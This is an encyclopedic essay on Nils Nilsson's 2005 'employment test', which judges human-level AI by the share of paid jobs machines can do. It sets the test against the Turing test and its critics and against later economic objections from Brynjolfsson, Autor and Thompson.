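# The employment test: judging human-level AI by the jobs machines can do

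## Why researchers wanted a replacement for the conversation test

In 2005 the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test as a measure of human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a machine or set of machines that can do the things human intelligence allows people to do. The test measures what fraction of ordinary paid jobs machines can do acceptably. The Turing test, which is older and far more famous, requires a machine to pass for a person in a typed conversation. By 2005 it was fifty-five years old, and hardly anyone who built AI systems was still trying to pass it. Their reasons for giving up on it largely explain why Nilsson based his test on jobs.

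### Turing's game

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced it with a parlor game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and it does well if the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before.

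Most later accounts drop the man and the woman. *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012) describes the standard version, in which a computer and a person sit in separate rooms and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The computer counts as intelligent if the interrogator cannot tell them apart. The 70 percent figure often cited as a pass mark was a forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions.

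Turing restricted the test to text because he wanted a sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities, and saw no reason to penalize a machine for doing badly in beauty contests. He also foresaw the objection that a machine might lose because it thinks quite differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it wouldn't matter if a machine did play well. The test can therefore provide good evidence that a machine is intelligent, but may provide very little evidence that one isn't.

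The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the conversation test by arguing that nothing could win it fairly without being able to perform indefinitely many other intelligent actions. In his view, a conversation could therefore test the whole range of human intellect. Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, defended indistinguishability from a person as a scientific criterion.

### The case against it

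The most thorough attack came in 1995, when Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, told their fellow AI researchers to move the test "from the textbooks to the history books". They objected first that it rewards pretense, and said that success calls for "an artificial con artist". To pass, a machine must hide whatever it does better than people. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred. Hayes and Ford found the same trick in the Loebner Prize, a contest begun in 1991 in which judges hold typed conversations with programs and with people. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at the speed of a human typist. Some judges also took a real woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed, informative paragraphs.

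They also thought the game was a badly designed experiment. Psychology students learn early never to set up a study whose result is that nobody detected a difference, because there may have been no difference or nobody may have looked hard enough. Similarly, if a judge fails to spot the machine, either the machine is intelligent or the judge asked poor questions. To decide which, one must already know what questions would reveal intelligence, and Turing had hoped to avoid arguing about that. Judges' expectations also change over time. Eliza, a chatbot of the 1960s, struck some of its first users as quite human, but in the Loebner contest a hint of Eliza's manner was enough to give a program away at once. The same program could therefore pass in one decade and fail in the next.

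The game also gives no partial credit. Hayes and Ford pointed out that a man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of his remarks would nearly always lose the original version. Whitby (1996), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, made the same complaint and added that the game gives no direct indication of how to succeed at it. Whitby also noted that Turing always wrote of a "game" and that commentators turned it into a "test". Much of this criticism therefore applies to the commentators rather than to Turing.

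Another problem is that a highly competent machine could fail the game because it never had a human childhood. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that a rigorous interrogator could always unmask a computer that had not experienced the world as people do, by asking questions that draw on the largely unconscious associations a person builds up over a lifetime. Such questions can even expose physical differences between the candidates. French presented this as a sign of the test's unsuspected power, but it supports the critics' case equally well.

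Critics also argued that trying to pass the test had not produced good research. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) found that the first Loebner contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Hayes and Ford blamed the test itself. They argued that it concentrated research on the most distinctively human parts of behavior, which they thought the least likely to yield general principles, and that it led the field to disown its successes. They compared AI to flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, with feathers, flapping wings and even beaks, which was sensible while nobody knew which features mattered. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift and stability as separate problems, solved them one at a time, and built an airplane that flew without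 resembling a bird.

Hayes and Ford concluded that AI researchers should give up human-level intelligence as a goal. Their complaints don't support going that far, because a functional goal can still be very broad. Someone could want machines that can do whatever people can do without caring whether those machines resemble people.

### What a useful test would need

Ten years later, in the same anniversary issue of *AI Magazine* that carried Nilsson's proposal, the computer scientist Paul Cohen asked which challenges lead researchers to build more capable machines. He set aside the question of whether machines can think, because he thought an answer would not change anyone's work. By his standard, Turing's test was "a goal, not a test". It was so far out of reach in 2005 that few people tried it. When Cohen asked one program entered for the Loebner Prize whether its nose was between its mouth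 and its eyes, it replied that it couldn't tell him. Those who did try the test learned almost nothing from it. Cohen compared this to failing a job interview and getting the same form letter as every other rejected candidate.

Better programs would cure the first of these troubles. They would do nothing for the second, and most of Cohen's criteria deal with it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Turing's test |
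|---|---|---|
| Graduated difficulty | A series of challenges, each slightly out of reach, leading to a distant goal | A single hurdle |
| Diagnostic feedback | A failed attempt shows what worked and what did not | A verdict without reasons |
| Open and repeatable scoring | Anyone can see why an attempt got its score; if possible a computer does the scoring | Rests on the skill of the judge |
| Ample rope | The task is long enough for a system to make telling mistakes | Meets it |
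| Universal coverage | The system must handle any case within a wide scope, even if it handles many of them poorly | Meets it |

Cohen also wanted a challenge to be cheap to enter and exciting enough to hold people's interest. Contestants should share their technology, and each year's work should build on the last. His model was robot soccer. Its organizers have an easily understood goal, to beat the human world champions within fifty years, and they tighten the rules every year without putting the next stage beyond reach. For a test of language and knowledge, Cohen suggested "Handy Andy", named after a college student who sold term papers, in which a program would have to produce a five-page report on any subject. In the first year the reports might be pasted together from scraps of web text. Later ones should show some understanding and eventually include some original writing.

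Universal coverage was the criterion Cohen expected colleagues to resist. He preferred a system that did everything badly to one that did a single thing well. To him, a program that played any two-person strategy game, however poorly, was a good start, while a brilliant chess program belonged to the past. He argued that children are clumsy at most things, yet are complete agents who improve at everything. Half a century of AI engineering had also made him doubt that anyone would achieve breadth by first excelling at one narrow task.

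A count of jobs does well on the first row of the table, because the result is a fraction that can rise year by year. Scoring looks harder, because a computer can grade a translation overnight but could hardly grade a year's work by a nurse or an office manager.

### Nilsson, and the narrowing of AI

Nilsson was himself an AI researcher. He spent more than two decades at SRI, a research institute in California, and later became a professor at Stanford University. At SRI he worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot that could plan its own actions. He helped devise A*, which finds the shortest route to a goal, and STRIPS, which plans a sequence of actions. Both methods came out of the Shakey project, and students still learn them.

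When Nilsson entered the field, its leaders had no doubt that they were pursuing general intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver in 1957. According to the textbook chapter *GPS*, they wanted one program to handle every kind of problem, as long as someone first described the problem in a form it could use. Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon said that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind in the "visible future". In 1965 Simon restated the ambition in terms of work, predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

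The commercial success of those twenty years was instead the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. It is the standard example of a special-purpose system, one built for a single kind of work. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described typical programs as "sharply focused on a single task", citing Mycin, which diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. They also noted that a weakness of these programs is that they often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. Critics called expert systems brittle. Hayes and Ford replied that nobody complains when any other machine performs only its intended task, and said they looked forward to owning several "idiot savants" for mowing the lawn and preparing taxes.

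Nilsson developed most of the ideas behind the employment test in two earlier essays. The first, *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), argued that AI would greatly reduce the need for human labor, and that people should on the whole welcome this, since most of them would rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. The essay was about economics and did not yet propose labor as a measure of progress in AI, but its forecast assumed that machines would come to do most of what people do for pay.

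The second essay, Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995), complained that the field had made a major shift from general-purpose programs to highly specialized "performance programs". Nilsson thought that building these was important but had not, by itself, brought AI any closer to its original goal. He proposed treating the specialized programs as tools and building general programs that could find out which tools were available and learn to use them, much as a person learns to use a calculator. He called such systems "habile". In 1996 he turned the idea into a challenge that reads much like a job description. A robot would run errands in an ordinary office building, do or learn any task that the occupants might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, and work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson explained that the builders could not foresee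 every request, so the robot would have to learn some of its duties on the spot.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, also lamented that the field neglected its deepest long-range goals, according to a recollection in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" became popular for a similar reason. Around 2000, researchers who disliked the emphasis on single tasks such as chess wanted a name for the field's original aim, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Some researchers still oppose that aim. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AI should seek superhuman performance through specialization instead of striving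 for generality.

Mycin also shows why it matters whether one counts tasks or jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as choosing an antibiotic for a patient with known symptoms, while a job is all the tasks, duties and responsibilities that an employer hires one worker to carry out. A hospital doctor also examines patients, talks to frightened relatives, supervises juniors and answers for mistakes, so a program can choose antibiotics better than the doctor and still be far from able to do the doctor's job.

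Using jobs as a measure also requires a list of them. Governments keep such lists, mainly to match workers with vacancies and to compile labor statistics. One source of job titles in 2005 was America's Job Bank, a public listing of vacancies that has since closed. O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors, also describes the tasks and skills that belong to each occupation. Neither had anything to do with AI, and they are appealing as a yardstick partly because the people who compiled them had no stake in whether machines would do well.

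## What Nilsson proposed in 2005 and the reasons he gave

Nilsson published his proposal in the winter 2005 issue of *AI Magazine*, under the title "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" He claimed that machines with real human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. He turned this claim into a test and recommended a way to build machines that could pass it.

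### The rule and the score

Nilsson reasoned that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people can do, including paid jobs. He therefore suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes new technology, has reprinted the passage in which he wrote that programs must be able to do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" to pass. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably.

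Nilsson's statement of the test contains no formula. On the simplest reading, which gives every job title the same weight, the score is

share of jobs = jobs on the list that machines can do acceptably ÷ all jobs on the list.

If the list had 1,500 jobs, machines that could do 300 of them would score 20 percent, and each additional job would add about 0.07 percentage points.

Nilsson was less exact about the pass mark. He referred to "many" human activities in his premise, "the jobs" that humans do in his rule, and "most" paid tasks in the article's summary. If machines could do nine jobs in ten, readers could reasonably disagree about whether the machines had passed. The vagueness matters little for the score itself, because the percentage of jobs machines can do doesn't depend on where the pass mark is set.

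The word "acceptably" also leaves room for argument. The natural standard is whether an employer would keep a human worker who did the job that well. That standard is well below the level of the best people in the trade, and it is below the average too, since most proofreaders who are worse than the median stay employed.

Later paraphrases changed what the test requires. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* describes it as a machine performing an economically important job at least as well as humans do. This sets a higher standard for each job but requires only one. A program that outdid every human proofreader would pass Wikipedia's version, but in Nilsson's count it would add only one of more than 1,500 job titles. The condition of economic importance may have come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *What is AGI?*, which joins separate passages of Nilsson's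 article into one statement and adds some connecting words. Nilsson's original rule covers the jobs people ordinarily do, whether or not they are economically important.

### The jobs on the list

Nilsson took the jobs for his test from America's Job Bank, the public listing of vacancies. Its catalog had more than 1,500 job titles, and he printed a sample of 22: computer programmer; dishwasher; engine and other machine assembler; farm, greenhouse or nursery worker; financial examiner; geographer; hand packer and packager; home health aide; library assistant; lodging manager; maid and housekeeping cleaner; marriage and family counselor; meeting and convention planner; paralegal; procurement and sales engineer; proofreader; receptionist; retail salesperson; roofer's helper; security guard; small engine repairer; and tour guide and escort.

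Nilsson's list includes no surgeon, physicist or chief executive. The Foresight Institute points out that some of the jobs require special training and years of experience, some are open to the average person at once, and most lie somewhere in between. Nilsson evidently wanted a fair sample of what people can do rather than only the most intellectually demanding work, and for that purpose a dishwasher's job counts as much as a geographer's.

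Even the humbler jobs on Nilsson's list are demanding. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that nobody would ever build a robot that could make coffee in a house it had never entered. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and several colleagues later proposed this task as a complete test of general intelligence. The robot would have to find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do, and find the coffee. The Foresight Institute notes that the job of maid and housekeeping cleaner, which is on Nilsson's list, already includes all of this and more.

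### Why jobs instead of conversation

Nilsson's test uses jobs that people actually do, whereas the task in Turing's test, convincing someone by typing that you are human, hardly ever arises outside a laboratory. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes Nilsson's test as being about doing useful, practical things and Turing's as being about fooling people. It treats Nilsson's as the "pragmatic" way of characterizing general intelligence, alongside four rival approaches based on psychology, mathematics, a system's adaptation to its environment, and the theory of complex systems.

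Judging machines by the jobs they can do answers Hayes and Ford's complaint about pretense, since a machine working as a financial examiner has no reason to slow its arithmetic or make mistakes to seem human. It also reduces, but does not eliminate, French's difficulty about machines without a human childhood. A machine can assemble engines without having had a childhood, but a machine working as a marriage counselor could not keep its clients without some idea of how people grow up.

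Jobs also draw on many different abilities, and the history of AI gave Nilsson good reason to want a broad test. MIRI recalls that Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. They cautioned that there might be a trick for playing chess that was as effective as the wheel and as different from the human method as the wheel is from the leg, though they saw no sign of one. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Machines later beat the best players without getting any closer to being able to do a job such as running a hotel.

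MIRI's other example is the driverless car. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken such a car as proof of general intelligence, but Google's engineers made the problem easier by first mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country with high precision. Any single achievement may have a shortcut like this. Shortcuts are less likely to work on a long and varied list of jobs, because a trick for packing boxes doesn't help with frightened patients or angry guests. Engineers might still find a separate trick for each job, and whether many special-purpose machines could pass the test this way is one of the main disputes about it.

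The third attraction is that the employment test gives partial credit, which the imitation game does not. This fits Nilsson's general view of intelligence. In the preface to his history of AI, he defines it as the quality that lets an entity function "appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Because different environments require different capabilities, he thought there were several scales of intelligence, all without sharp breaks. If he was right, there is no threshold for a pass-or-fail test to detect, and a fraction describes machines' progress more accurately.

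Measuring progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do also has the advantage of assuming nothing about which abilities come first, since AI has not developed in the order that children do. Nilsson (2008), in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a set of lecture slides, included a graph of AI's progress that he credited to Peter Hart, who had worked with him on A*. The graph plots age against date, with a forty-year-old diagnostician at about 1970, a twenty-year-old hot-rod driver at 2005, and a ten-year-old human at a year marked only with question marks. It jokingly suggests that AI seemed to be growing younger. A count of jobs can accommodate this order because it can include the diagnostician's job before the errand boy's, which a scale running from childish tasks to expert ones could not do.

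In his 2009 manuscript, Nilsson also made an economic argument, but he used it to explain why research toward human-level AI would continue rather than to justify the test. He thought the prospect of employing machines in place of more expensive people would create an irresistible urge to build machines that could do what people do for pay. He also expected scientific curiosity to sustain the research, since people who want to understand the brain would keep building computational models of what it does. The economic motive helps the test because someone stands to gain from each increase in the share of jobs machines can do, so researchers don't have to be persuaded to try, as they had to be for Turing's game.

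### "Far too difficult"

Nilsson thought his test might be more stringent than Turing's. He expected colleagues who themselves wanted to build human-level AI to object that the test was far too difficult and that AI would never automate all of those jobs. His reply was to ask what they supposed human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

Nilsson is arguing about what "human-level AI" means, and he offers no evidence that machines could do the jobs. A colleague who believes that no machine will ever counsel a married couple may be right. But by Nilsson's argument, that colleague should say either that human-level AI is impossible or that the field has a lesser goal, and should stop calling that lesser goal human-level AI. Nilsson makes the same demand in his title, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!"

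The reply has a gap, because although humans do all of those things collectively, no one person is a geographer, a paralegal, a roofer's helper and a small engine repairer. If human-level means the level of a single human being, the test is far too demanding. MIRI concedes that its own version, in which machines would take a vocational exam for each job on a standard list, is a bit "unfair" because probably no human could pass every exam. It answers that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. A general intelligence with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could presumably train much faster.

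The answer is reasonable, but it changes what the test measures. On this view, humans and the machine share the capacity to learn any job on the list, and the jobs themselves are evidence of that capacity. Nilsson's recommendation about how to build the machine, described below, also supports this view.

MIRI's essay ranks four proposed tests by their apparent difficulty, starting with the easiest. The first is a version of the Loebner Prize in which a program has to fool half the judges during thirty minutes of conversation while also interpreting sound and pictures. The second is the coffee test, and the third is a "robot college student" test, in which a robot has to enroll at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. The employment test is ranked hardest, but the essay still leans toward it as a working definition.

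Difficulty is a weaker objection to a test with a graduated score. Someone who automates the hand packer's job raises the score by one job title and learns which of the machine's abilities were good enough, feedback that Cohen found lacking in Turing's test. The test can be useful even if machines can't do every job on the list for decades.

### Capability, not replacement

Later in the article, Nilsson qualified his rule, which could be read as requiring that machines have already replaced people in their jobs. In a sentence that MIRI quotes, he wrote that "we can finesse the matter" of whether anyone has actually automated human jobs. He wanted the test to establish whether we have the capability to automate them. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

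The qualification was needed because a job can disappear without being automated. The buggy-whip trade, for example, collapsed when cars replaced horse-drawn carriages. If a list of jobs from 1900 had included whip-making, and a job counted only when machines had taken it over from people, AI could never have reached a full score, however capable it became. A test of capability avoids this problem, because one can still ask whether a machine could make a buggy whip if somebody wanted one.

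The same reasoning applies to jobs that survive for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. A hotel may keep its receptionist because guests like her, or because a machine costs more than she does. Her continued employment doesn't show that a machine would do the work badly. An employer might also replace her with a machine that does the job worse. Whether employers adopt a machine is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it can do the job well, and Nilsson's test concerns only what machines can do.

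Testing for capability rather than adoption makes Nilsson's test harder to carry out. Anyone can check payrolls and official statistics to see whether a country employs fewer typists than it used to, but someone has to arrange a demonstration of what a machine can do. MIRI suggests using vocational exams, such as those for the American commercial driver's license, which requires both a written exam and a driving exam. Few of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs have a ready-made exam like this. A lodging manager's work extends over months, and much of its quality shows only when something goes wrong.

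### One system that can learn any job

The rule allows a laboratory to raise its score by building a separate special-purpose system for each job, such as dishwashing or proofreading, but Nilsson advised against this. He argued for general-purpose, educable systems that could learn, and be taught, any of the thousands of jobs people do. A builder would start with a system that had minimal, though still extensive, built-in capabilities and then teach it.

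The idea extends the "habile" programs of his 1995 essay, which were to use specialized programs as tools. It also has an older source in the theory of computing. Nilsson opened his 2008 lecture with Turing's remark that we do not need a different machine for each job, because a single universal machine can be programmed to do them all. An educable system would go further and replace much of the programming with teaching, just as a new hotel receptionist learns the job from whoever is on the desk.

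Goertzel writes that when the context or task of a narrow AI system changes even a little, people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well as it did. Jobs change in small ways all the time, such as when a restaurant buys new pans, a tax form gains a page, or a tour guide's museum closes a wing. A collection of 1,500 special-purpose systems would need many engineers to keep its score from falling.

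The difficult part was deciding how much to build in at the start. Nilsson specified the ability to improve through learning, and said that many other abilities would have to accompany it. It is hard to keep built-in abilities both "minimal" and "extensive", and the people whose ideas he drew on balanced the two differently. In the 2008 slides he named three examples of the approach, under the heading of "educating" educable programs.

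The oldest is the child program Turing proposed in 1950, in the paper that introduced the imitation game. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to simulate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that the program would be easy to write. As an alternative, he considered building in a complete system of logical inference from the start. According to Proudfoot (2017), Turing regarded learning as the key to intelligence and as early as 1947 had called for a machine that could learn from experience. AI researchers largely ignored the child machine for many years, until roboticists set out to build machines with the cognitive capacities of human infants.

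Nicholas Cassimatis, an American AI researcher, proposed building in more than Turing had hoped would be necessary. His "cognitive substrate" is a fairly small set of abilities, such as reasoning about time, space, causes, and other people's beliefs and desires. He conjectured that these abilities underlie nearly everything else the mind does, so a machine that had them could acquire the rest by adapting them. Douglas Lenat went furthest with his project Cyc, for which people wrote down common-sense knowledge by hand as millions of logical sentences. The "bootstrapping" in Nilsson's slide refers to the hope that Cyc would eventually know enough to keep learning on its own.

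Nilsson returned to the question in his 2009 manuscript, where he took a list of abilities from the roboticist Rodney Brooks: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He believed that work toward these would be an important and perhaps necessary step to human-level AI. Once machines had these abilities, researchers could educate them the way people educate one another. He also expected the abilities to be very hard to achieve. Brooks's list dates from 2008, so it cannot have shaped the 2005 proposal, but it is the most concrete account Nilsson gave of what a teachable machine would need at the outset.

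Nilsson based his approach to teaching on Marvin Minsky's 1961 argument that a learning system could not come to handle very hard problems without a graded sequence of easier ones. Each problem must be solvable by fairly simple combinations of the methods developed for earlier problems. The only alternatives Minsky saw were to supply advanced resources at the start or to repeat something like the vast explorations of evolution. Nilsson thought that AI had been trying both and had produced useful tools, but no human-level intelligence. A list of occupations is easy to arrange as a graded sequence because employers already distinguish the helper's job from the manager's, although Nilsson did not propose using the list as a syllabus.

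He was less committed to this recommendation than to the test. His 2008 slides list education as one of six approaches that AI researchers had tried. The others were programming particular activities, such as playing games; programming particular processes, such as logical reasoning; imitating the brain; simulating simple organisms; and simulating evolution. His answer to which would succeed was "We'll have to wait and see!" A reader can therefore accept the employment test without accepting that an educable system is the way to reach a full score on it.

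### The restatements of 2008 and 2009

Nilsson presented the test in its simplest form in an April 2008 lecture to a Stanford class on symbolic systems. He asked how we would know whether a computational system was intelligent and listed two answers, the Turing test and the "employment" test. He then showed the same 22 job titles and asked whether those jobs could be automated. As he had specified in 2005, the question was about what could be automated, not what employers had automated. Toward the end, he observed that people in many fields were using AI's technical tools, but that little work was being done toward human-level AI.

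In the 2009 manuscript Nilsson repeated the 2005 rule and explained that he meant every kind of paid job, from skilled and unskilled labor to managerial and office work. He added that he thought human-level AI implies "(at least) knowing how to build" machines that can do the work employers now pay people for.

In that sentence, "knowing how to build" is a weaker requirement than having built, so a society could meet the condition without a single robot at work. "Now" ties the comparison to present jobs, so the target does not move when new occupations appear. "At least" makes the ability to do paid work a necessary condition of human-level AI but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

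Nilsson was less guarded on this last point in the original article. In its summary he said only that human-level AI would imply the automation of most paid tasks, which is the same necessary condition. But he also offered the test as a replacement for Turing's and wrote of passing it, and people naturally take passing a test of human-level intelligence to mean having that intelligence. By 2009 he presented the employment test more modestly, as one of several that "could be taken as helping to define" human-level AI.

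"At least" also allows for a machine that exceeds human level, as one that could do every human job very likely would. Goertzel makes this argument about the term "human-level AI". Computers already multiply large numbers far better than people do, and a machine that matched people in every respect would very probably exceed them in many. He therefore prefers "human-capable" for a system that is at least as intelligent as people in each important way that people are intelligent. Nilsson kept the older term. He expected somebody to achieve human-level AI, probably within the century, but declined to give a more precise date.

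## The view that human work is the wrong target

Several people have argued, first on engineering grounds and later on economic ones, that human-level AI is a poor goal even if, as Nilsson believed, it is possible. Some of their arguments are objections only to trying to build machines that can do everyone's job. A reader could accept those and still want to know the share of jobs machines can do, just as health officials count smokers without wanting more of them. If their other arguments are right, the share itself is misleading.

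### "Not in short supply"

Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes published an attack on the Turing test in 1995 and returned to the subject in a 1998 article, "On Computational Wings". According to Nilsson, who answered the article in his 2009 manuscript, they argued that programs already outperform people in many areas, so human level may be too modest a goal. They also argued that AI doesn't need to copy people any more than airplanes need to copy birds. They observed that the world has plenty of people and reliable ways of making more, and concluded that human cognition "is not in short supply".

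Hayes and Ford had already made the joke about supply in their 1995 paper. They thought a truly human-like program would be nearly useless, because people value programs for doing what humans can't. They preferred machines that would amplify thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscle. They also didn't expect engineers to match nature at everything. Airplanes can fly at Mach 3, but they will probably never land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea.

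The comparison with flight does little to weaken Nilsson's test, because the test allows a machine to do a job by any method. A machine that washes dishes by spraying hot water inside a steel box is as acceptable as a robot that uses a sponge.

Nilsson accepted that machines could do some things better than people, but replied that there were still "many, many" human skills nobody knew how to automate. He expected researchers to keep trying because of the prospect of cheaper labor and curiosity about the brain. Cheaper labor is a good answer to the point about supply, and he thought it would tempt employers "no matter how many humans there might be". A bookkeeper expects a salary however many other bookkeepers there are, so a cheaper machine is still worth having. Curiosity about the brain is a weaker reason to use the employment test, since a machine might do every job on the list without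 researchers learning anything about brains.

These are forecasts, and Ford and Hayes could have agreed with every word while regretting it.

In a later editorial, *Cognitive Orthoses*, Ford, Hayes and colleagues (2015) criticized the measurement as well as the aim. They complained that researchers judge AI by comparing it with human performance, and likened this to faulting aircraft for not landing in trees. They wanted AI to produce "cognitive orthoses", devices that extend a person's thinking as eyeglasses extend sight. They noted that eyeglasses would never pass a Turing test for being an eye, and that what matters is how well the glasses fit the wearer. In a talk abstract, Ford (2019) described people and machines reasoning together as the most interesting case.

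This objection applies to Nilsson's score. Eyeglasses have kept millions of people at work, but they can't do any job themselves. A program that doubled what every paralegal could get through might add nothing to the share of jobs machines can do, while a mediocre but acceptable proofreading program would add one title. The share is therefore a bad measure of how useful AI is. But Nilsson offered it as a measure of progress toward human-level AI, and the editorial doesn't refute that narrower claim.

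### The Turing Trap

Hayes and Ford thought that matching human workers was mostly pointless, and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks it could do real harm. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he quotes Nilsson's statement that real human-level AI would imply that machines could do most paid tasks, as well as Nilsson's contrast between "strong AI", which aims at human level, and "weak AI", which aims to help people. He remarks that, given those names, strong AI unsurprisingly attracted many of the best minds. He prefers to call these aims automation and augmentation.

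A machine automates when it substitutes for a worker by doing what she already does. It augments when it lets people do things they could not do before, so that worker and machine make each other more valuable. Both raise output per hour of labor, but the gains from automation tend to go to the machine's owners, and the gains from augmentation to workers. An employer will pay more, for example, for someone who can drive a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. Jet engines greatly increased the number of passenger-miles a pilot could fly in an hour, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose. Brynjolfsson believes that augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, citing a more than tenfold rise in median hourly pay since 1820, but he doesn't assume that the pattern will last.

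The distinction between automation and augmentation is blurry because one machine can do both. A bulldozer augments its driver and replaces a gang of men with shovels, so whether a technology counts as automation depends on which workers one considers.

To show the limits of automation, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, built machines 3,500 years ago that did all the work his fellow Greeks were doing, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts, and chanting over the sick. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because getting the same goods and services without labor can improve life only so much. Most of the value created since then has come from goods that no ancient king could buy. In a preprint of the essay, Brynjolfsson adds that Jeff Bezos would have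 cut costs only a little by putting robot cashiers in existing bookshops, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

The Greek example is partly about measurement. Daedalus's machines would score 100 percent on a list of Bronze Age occupations, but they couldn't make penicillin. A full score covers only the jobs that existed when the list was made, and lists go out of date quickly. According to Brynjolfsson, 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

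But the example assumes machines that can only perform existing tasks. People eventually invented penicillin, and a machine that could learn any job a Greek could learn might also have learned later jobs, including the inventor's. Brynjolfsson's argument is therefore strong against a collection of special-purpose systems but much weaker against the educable system Nilsson recommended. A modern list of occupations also includes chemists and engineers, whose jobs include making things nobody has made before.

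Brynjolfsson's main concern is that people would lose power if machines replaced their work. Most economically valuable knowledge has always been in people's heads, and no one person knows enough to run even a medium-sized business. Workers can't sign their knowledge over to an employer, so an employer who needs it has to keep paying them and, to some extent, listening to them. Once a machine has the knowledge, a company can own it, transfer it and concentrate it. The output of a fully automated economy could still be shared widely, but the people living on their share would have nothing to withhold if the owners of the machines decided to give them less. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, because those who had lost their power would have no way to get it back.

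He doesn't expect the market to prevent this. When a worker loses her livelihood, some of the cost falls on her community and never appears in her employer's accounts. Copying an existing human skill is also tempting. Researchers know the task is possible because people already do it. Managers see payroll as their largest expense, and they can easily compare a machine with a worker on a familiar task.

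The share of jobs machines can do is still worth measuring. A worker's bargaining position weakens once her employer could replace her with a machine at a tolerable cost, even if he never does. Nilsson's test measures whether machines could do her job, so anyone who fears the trap has good reason to want the score, along with the cost of the machines, which Nilsson left out. The danger comes from using the score as a target. Cohen wanted challenges that would attract researchers and guide their work. A popular employment test would guide them toward substitution, because it awards no points for augmentation.

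Brynjolfsson also thought whole jobs were "brutally difficult" to automate. A program might read mammograms better than a radiologist, but O*NET listed 26 other tasks for the job, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some tasks in most of them but not every task in any of them. The study predates today's AI systems, so it doesn't show what they can do. It does show that machines can take over a good deal of work while the number of fully automated jobs stays at zero.

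### Which tasks the machines take

Partial automation can also raise the pay of the workers who remain. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States. Forty years ago, both occupations looked likely to disappear because they involved many routine tasks that programmers could turn into explicit rules. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39 percent and their employment has fallen 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13 percent, while their employment has grown 175 percent.

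Autor and Thompson explain the difference by whether computers took over the expert or the inexpert part of each job. Accounting software did the filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do that work, so it paid better. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving workers mostly to count and stock shelves. Pay fell because far more people could do that.

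To test the idea more widely, they followed 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialized the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall. These are associations, and other changes also affected jobs in those decades. For instance, the growth of online shopping must account for some of the demand for people to handle stock.

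These findings complicate Brynjolfsson's division, because accounting software automated part of the clerks' work and still raised the pay of those who remained. They also show that Nilsson's score can't be used to forecast wages or employment. If machines can't fully do either clerk's job, neither job raises the score, even though one became scarcer and better paid and the other more common and worse paid.

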